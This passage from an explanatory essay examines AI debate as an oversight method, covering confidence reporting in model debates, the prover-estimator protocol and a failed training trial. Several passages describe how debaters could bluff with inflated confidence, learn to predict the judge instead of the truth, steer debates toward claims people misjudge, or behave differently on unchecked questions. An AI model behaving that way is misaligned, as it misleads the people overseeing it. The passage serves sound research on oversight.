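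In an example from Zhu and colleagues, the argument seems to have mattered more than the confidence. The question was which phase the Moon is in if it sets at noon. Only one of the five copies correctly chose the third quarter, with a confidence of 2. Two chose the waning crescent, with a combined confidence of 5, and two chose the full moon, with a combined confidence of 6, so a vote weighted by confidence would have picked the full moon. One of the copies that had chosen the full moon then switched to the third quarter, citing the lone copy's reasoning, and raised its confidence to 8.

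The wording of these debates is also weak evidence of what the models believed. During training, the copies began to ignore one another and give only a final answer, so Zhu and colleagues rewarded phrases such as "I agree", "convinced" and "skeptical". A copy may therefore have written "skeptical" because the word was rewarded, whether or not it had doubts.

### Adding confidence through the prompt

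Confidence can also be added to a debate without training the models. In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, Lin and Hooi (2025) had GPT-4o-mini debate either Llama-3.1-70B or Phi-4 for three rounds, with or without a confidence score from 0 to 100 beside each answer. The score was either stated by the model or estimated from its token probabilities. In most versions, Lin and Hooi adjusted the scores using questions with known answers.

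With stated and adjusted confidence, accuracy rose by 2.9 to 4.8 points in all eight combinations of models and tests. The largest gain was on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, where GPT-4o-mini and Llama went from 78.3% to 83.1%. On one set of arithmetic problems, however, Phi-4 scored higher alone (76%) than in the debate with confidence (73%).

When the two models disagreed, Lin and Hooi picked one of their answers at random in the version without confidence and took the more confident model's answer in the version with it. This difference explains little of the five-point gain on MMLU. The models' own final answers averaged about 78% accuracy without confidence and 82% with it, so nearly four of the five points came from better answers.

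It is less clear that the information in the scores produced those better answers. When Lin and Hooi left the stated scores unadjusted, accuracy still reached about 83%, even though the correct model was the more confident one in only 47.5% of the opening disagreements between GPT-4o-mini and Llama on MMLU. That share rose to 66% after one exchange. Only the prompts with confidence scores told the models to look more closely at low-confidence answers, so some of the gain may have come from that extra scrutiny.

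Models don't always read the scores accurately either. In one published transcript, GPT-4o-mini changed its answer after its partner pointed out that maize comes from the Americas, so ancient Chinese farmers could not have grown it. It later justified the change by saying its partner had a confidence of 92, although the transcript shows scores of 85 and 84.

Lin and Hooi's figures are also relevant to the break-even rule for showing confidence to a judge, which depends on how often the right side sounds more confident. With unadjusted stated scores, the right model was more confident in 41% to 67% of opening disagreements, depending on the models and the test. With adjusted scores, the range was 58% to 85%. The judges in the earlier table had break-even rates between 56% and 95%, so the adjustment could make confidence worth showing to some of them.

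However, the adjustment improved these shares by putting two different models on one scale. If one model tends to overstate its confidence more than the other, lowering its scores can change which model appears more confident. Debates between two copies of one model could not gain in this way, because both copies would receive the same adjustment and the more confident copy would remain so.

### Combining confidence outside the debate

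Elahi and colleagues retested Lin and Hooi's method in June 2026 with other models and mostly other tests, and found almost no benefit. Showing stated confidence changed the accuracy score by less than one point compared with plain debate on each of five tests, including MMLU. On the four tests other than MMLU, which covered reading questions, hate speech and people's stances on issues, both kinds of debate did worse than the better model working alone.

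The paper's own method uses the models' confidence after the debate to estimate how likely the final answer is to be right. Two models answer separately, read each other's reasoning and answer again. For each model, the method keeps the second answer only if the model's confidence rose by more than a set amount. It then combines the two models' confidence values, *c*, using log-odds, ln(*c* / (1 − *c*)).

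Suppose the models give the same answer with 80% and 70% confidence. If their evidence were independent, we could add their log-odds to get a combined confidence of 90%. But the models have read each other's reasoning and often make the same mistakes, so adding the log-odds counts some evidence twice. Elahi and colleagues therefore multiplied the summed log-odds by a discount factor fitted to questions with known answers. The factor was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, with a median of 0.65. In the example, a factor of 0.65 reduces the combined confidence to 81%, just above the first model's 80%.

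If the models disagree, the method subtracts the log-odds instead. If one model assigns its answer a probability of 80% and the other assigns its own 70%, the first has about a 59% chance of being right after the same discount. A judge who saw those two probabilities in a debate might easily treat the difference as more decisive than that.

Across 30 pairings of models and tests, the combined confidence separated right final answers from wrong ones better than a single model's confidence did, with or without debate. The method did not consistently improve the answers. In AI debate, people would most likely use it to choose which verdicts to check, without showing the confidence to the judge.

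### What changes when debaters are paid to win

A model in these experiments can adopt its partner's answer without penalty, and in the study by Zhu and colleagues it received a higher reward for doing so when the partner was right. A debater would lose by adopting its opponent's answer. Admitting low confidence is also harmless in a cooperative group, but it may make a debater lose. The link between confidence and correctness could therefore disappear once the reward depends on winning, or reverse if debaters with weak cases bluff most. In the tally model, debate raises belief in the right answer from 60% towards 75% if the link holds, and lowers it towards 43% if the link reverses.

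The link may weaken even without competition. The models in Prasad and Nguyen's debates were badly overconfident, although nobody had trained them to win. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) notes that even cooperating models sometimes ignore correct counterarguments, and that an eloquent model with the wrong answer can sway the others.

Lin and Hooi included one method closer to AI debate, in which one model had to oppose the other's answer and a third participant decided between them. It did worse than plain cooperative debate in seven of eight comparisons, partly because the opposing model had to argue against answers it would otherwise have given. This method didn't use confidence or reward winning, so it shows only that assigning sides can change the results of cooperative debate.

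The confidence training itself is more likely to carry over to debate. Zhu and colleagues showed that small models trained with a scoring rule can learn to report confidence that separates their right answers from their wrong ones. Trainers could train a debater this way before assigning it a side, but only on questions whose answers they knew.

### Training without an answer key

All three methods relied on known answers. Zhu and colleagues needed them to calculate the reward, Lin and Hooi to adjust the scores, and Elahi and colleagues to fit the discount. Trainers have no such answers for the questions that debate is meant for, so they must score confidence against something else.

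Trainers can always score a debater's probability against the judge's verdict. But a proper scoring rule would then reward the debater for honestly forecasting whether the judge will agree with it. Suppose a debater is 90% sure that its answer is right but thinks the judge has only a 30% chance of following the proof. It would do best to report 30%. Trainers would be teaching the debater to predict the judge. The chance that the judge agrees and the chance that the answer is right differ most on the questions where the judge most needs help.

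The problem is worse if the judge sees the number first. Imagine a judge who trusts debaters completely and sides with one that reports *r* with probability *r*. The debater's expected logarithmic score is then

*r* ln *r* + (1 − *r*) ln(1 − *r*)

This is −0.69 at 50%, −0.33 at 90% and zero at 100%. The rule was designed to reward honesty, but it rewards debaters for claiming certainty because the claim makes the judge agree. Hiding the number until after the verdict would stop this, but the debater would still be learning to predict the judge. If the judge were nearly always right, the verdict would be a good substitute for the truth, but the judge would then have little need for the debaters' confidence.

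Trainers could instead find out the truth for a sample of questions, by paying for a long expert investigation or waiting for events to settle them. The sample can be small if the penalty is large. In the earlier model, a debater whose number sways the judge overstates its confidence by *Wk*/(2*L*). If trainers check only a share *s* of the questions, the average penalty shrinks in proportion, and the overstatement becomes

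*Wk* / (2*sL*)

With the earlier values of *W* = 1, *k* = 0.2 and *L* = 5, the overstatement is 2 percentage points when trainers check every question and 20 points when they check one in ten. Raising *L* to 50 reduces the 20 points to 2, but rare, heavy penalties make the reward noisier and training slower.

This works only if the debater cannot tell which questions the trainers will check. Trainers could meet that condition by checking a random sample of the questions they care about. But if some of those questions cannot be checked, the sample will contain only the ones that can, and trainers have to assume that the debater's honesty carries over to the rest.

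There is little evidence for that assumption. Zhu and colleagues found that accuracy also improved on two tests outside the training data, but their calibration figures appear to come from the same kinds of question as the training data. Lin and Hooi warn that their adjustments may need refitting for each new kind of question. Xiao and colleagues' model also needed adjusting on new questions but still ranked the answers well, so discrimination may carry over more easily than calibration. None of these models had an incentive to behave differently on questions that nobody would check.

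### Prover-estimator debate

The prover-estimator protocol, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed in 2025, avoids most of this problem because a person has to settle only one small claim in each debate. Under the full rules in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a debate runs as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the right answer is yes.
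2. The protocol draws yes or no at random, using that probability. The prover earns a small reward if the draw matches its answer.
3. The prover says whether the estimate is too low, too high or about right, and breaks the claim into smaller claims that would settle it.
4. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false among the smaller claims.
5. The protocol draws one combination using these probabilities and works out whether the larger claim would then be true. If the prover called the earlier estimate too low, it gains the result (1 for true, 0 for false) minus that estimate. If it called the estimate too high, it gains the reverse.
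6. The prover picks one of the smaller claims, and steps 3 to 5 repeat with that claim.
7. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim. The prover's bet on it pays in the same way, with the person's judgement in place of the random draw.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains, and the stakes rise with each round.

Suppose a bridge is safe exactly when its load figure is right and its steel meets the standard. Both are true, and the prover knows this. With one round of splitting, the stakes are 0.25 for the first draw, 0.5 for the consistency check and 1 for the human judgement. The table shows what the prover can expect to earn from three different estimators:

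| Probability of "safe" | Probability of each smaller claim | First draw | Consistency check | Human judgement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 90% | 0.125 | 0.155 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| 50% | 71% | 0.125 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.42 |

An estimator loses to the prover if it understates the chance that the bridge is safe, putting it at 50%. If it gives the two smaller claims 90% each, they imply an 81% chance that the bridge is safe, and the prover profits from the gap between 81% and 50%. If it lowers them to 71% each to stay consistent, the prover profits when the person finds that the load figure is right. The estimator loses least by giving the true probabilities.

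Suppose the bridge is unsafe because one of the two smaller claims is false, and neither side knows which. The prover says the bridge is safe. The estimator puts "safe" at 0% and reports that exactly one of the claims is false, with a 50% chance for each. The prover scores nothing on the first draw, the estimates are consistent, and a bet on either claim gains nothing on average. Against the same estimator, the prover would have scored 0.25 by answering "unsafe".

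The estimator's report expresses the honest debater's reply about RSA-2048 in numbers. That reply is a complete defence here, as long as the estimator can give probabilities for combinations of claims. If it could only give each claim a 50% probability, its estimates would again seem to allow a 25% chance that both were true, and the prover could profit from the gap between 25% and 0%.

### What the guarantees assume

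The theorem shows that an honest prover with a suitable argument can earn at least a certain amount, whatever the estimator does. It also shows that, for any prover, some estimator limits the prover's average earnings to about that amount multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly. The prover therefore does best by answering almost every question correctly.

A suitable argument must be stable, meaning that small errors about the smaller claims cannot greatly affect the conclusion. If each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion can change with probability at most *ρ*ε. For an argument whose steps must all hold, *ρ* equals the number of steps, so it is 2 for the bridge. A revision in July 2026 changed the definition of stability to correct an error in the original theorem.

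Less stable arguments give weaker training signals. With *d* rounds of splitting, the honest prover's guaranteed earnings are 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) of the final stake. This is a quarter for the bridge, but only 1/4,096 if *ρ* is 4 and there are five rounds. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as *ρ*^*d*, which is about 1,000 in that case. The computation the estimator needs also increases about eightfold with each extra claim in a split, so the prover has to divide its argument into only a few parts at a time.

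The prover must also know whether each claim in its argument is true, and the person must judge the last claim correctly. If people consistently misjudge some kind of claim, the prover can steer debates towards claims of that kind. Even when every condition holds, the theorem concerns average rewards over many questions, so the outcome of a single debate does not reliably show who was right.

A good estimator is the hardest part to obtain. The proof shows that one exists and need not be much more powerful than the prover, but it constructs the estimator by repeatedly correcting its probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has in practice. Training still has to find it. The paper recommends updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover, so that the estimator stays close to the best response. Models may also be poorly suited to the estimator's task, since Keramati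 and colleagues found token probabilities less informative for the model that checked an argument than for the one that made it.

### A trial in which the players did not learn

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained one copy of Llama-3.2-1B as the prover and another as the estimator. The questions came from QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test with passages that often run to several thousand words. Two stronger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge and labelled claims as true or false.

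After each batch of debates, Guan and Hou trained the estimator to reduce its Brier loss against these labels. After every fifth batch, they also updated the prover, rewarding it for exposing the estimator's mistakes and reaching correct answers.

Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear upward trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from the original model's. Training with 3-billion and 8-billion-parameter models was also unstable. In a transcript from the 3-billion-parameter version, the smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave almost everything a probability near 50%.

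Guan and Hou conclude that incentives can favour honesty in theory without giving ordinary training a usable signal. They do not see this as refuting the theory. Some of their wording goes further than their results support. They describe players exploiting the estimator's weaknesses, but the prover had barely changed, so it could not have learned to exploit much. They also say that the failure was not merely a matter of scale, yet they list small models and shallow debates among its likely causes.

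The theory's conditions did not hold in this trial. A prover that splits a claim into irrelevant parts has no stable argument, and it may be unable to determine whether the parts are true. Guan and Hou designed the rewards to follow the theory's aims, but they trained their estimator on labels for the smaller claims instead of on the bets. The labels should have made the estimator's task easier, but it still failed. Because the estimator used labels, the trial did not test whether the protocol can work without an answer key. It also did not test the protocol against deliberately hidden flaws.

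Zhu and colleagues had more success with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, which learned to report useful confidence before they began debating. Their task was easier because each model only had to judge its own answer. Guan and Hou similarly suggest that in future trials, researchers first make sure that the labels are reliable and the smaller claims relevant, then train the estimator until it is well calibrated, and only then let the prover compete against it. No known trial has done this with a frontier model, which should at least be able to break a claim into relevant parts.
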